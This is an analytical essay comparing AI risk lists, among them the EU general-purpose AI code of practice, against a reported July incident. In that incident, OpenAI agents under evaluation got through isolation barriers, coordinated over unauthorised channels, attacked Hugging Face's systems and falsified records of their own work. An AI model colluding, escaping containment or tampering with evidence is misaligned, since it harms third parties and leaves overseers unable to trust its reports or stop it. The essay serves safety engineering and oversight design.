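| Early warnings didn't lead to an adequate response | None | None |

The claims about causes in training come from OpenAI's own report, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check that report's claims. They looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

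### What each list misses

The Siemens list has no clear match. Schnitzer and colleagues drew it up around a network that classifies electrical measurements, so they had no reason to cover the possibility that a system might attack other computers or coordinate with copies of itself. "Incorrect data labels" fits only in the sense that somebody had treated an unsolvable task as solvable.

The code's list does much better, with a fitting source for five of the eight factors, and its drafters finished it a year before the attack. But some entries are very broad. "Misalignment with human intent" would fit almost anything an agent does wrong. "Colluding" is more useful because it suggests a specific test, such as giving agents separate tasks and checking whether they contact each other. OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that serious forms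 of unauthorised communication had increased during the run. A test for collusion would probably have revealed the problem.

Neither list covers the incident if every cause has to match an entry. The code's list of sources omits the faulty tasks and the poor response to warnings, although other parts of the chapter deal with both. The chapter requires providers to carry out rigorous evaluations and to decide who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks their handling of risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying, and adds a detailed checklist.

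The entry on offensive cyber capabilities leads providers to test how well a model can attack computers, preferably with few safeguards. The July attack grew out of such a test. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Unlike a track detector processing test images, an agent with tools can do harm during its evaluation, so the evaluation needs its own hazard analysis.

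The code also has a gap in timing. Signatories must carry out the full assessment at least before they put a model on the market. During development they can use lighter tests, unless the results show that more is needed. A model that its developer never intends to release may therefore never get the full assessment, and the model behind most of the attack was of this kind.

Mylius's analysis, published ten months before the attack, covers some similar failures. Its hazards include an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels, and two of its four unsafe actions are a late shutdown and a reset that leaves stored information intact. But Mylius left out evaluations before deployment and losses to other companies, so a team that copied the analysis exactly would not have considered an attack during an evaluation or harm to another company.

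### Can a fixed list work for an open-ended model?

The argument for lists is that they only have to name the tendencies behind behaviours, not every behaviour. "Brittleness" covers images that no engineer has seen, and "colluding" covers a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned for. Such tendencies can appear in any task, so they suit a list for a general-purpose model better than an entry on camera positions would. Developers can also extend a list as they learn from incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such cases and investigate the causes of the most serious.

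The opposing view is that no fixed list can cover open-ended behaviour. Dobbe's point that developers struggle to set reasonable safety requirements for large language models supports this view. So does the number of possible combinations, since choosing one capability, one propensity and one source from the third group gives 14 × 10 × 13, or 1,820. The attack on Hugging Face needed at least hacking skill, collusion and weak isolation, and no provider will write a scenario for every such combination.

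Agents can also interfere with the evidence. The code's sources of risk include a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. A model with this ability could behave differently in a test, whereas a pedestrian detector gives the same answer to the same image in a test and on the road. In July, the agents studied how to tamper with the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. A provider can therefore have evidence that a listed concern is under control, but that evidence may be wrong because the model has changed it.

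The sceptics are right that a claim of completeness is hard to defend, and it is even harder for a general-purpose model than for a train. But a list can still suggest good tests, as the entry on collusion does. Each use of a model can also have an operating domain, even if the model itself has none, which makes the problem less open-ended. In OpenAI's evaluation, the operating domain excluded internet access and contact between agents. Engineers can write both conditions as verifiable requirements.

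Besides testing the barriers in advance, engineers need to detect a breach and stop the agents in time. OpenAI had tested its barriers, but the agents got through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Regular drills could test whether staff do this in time.
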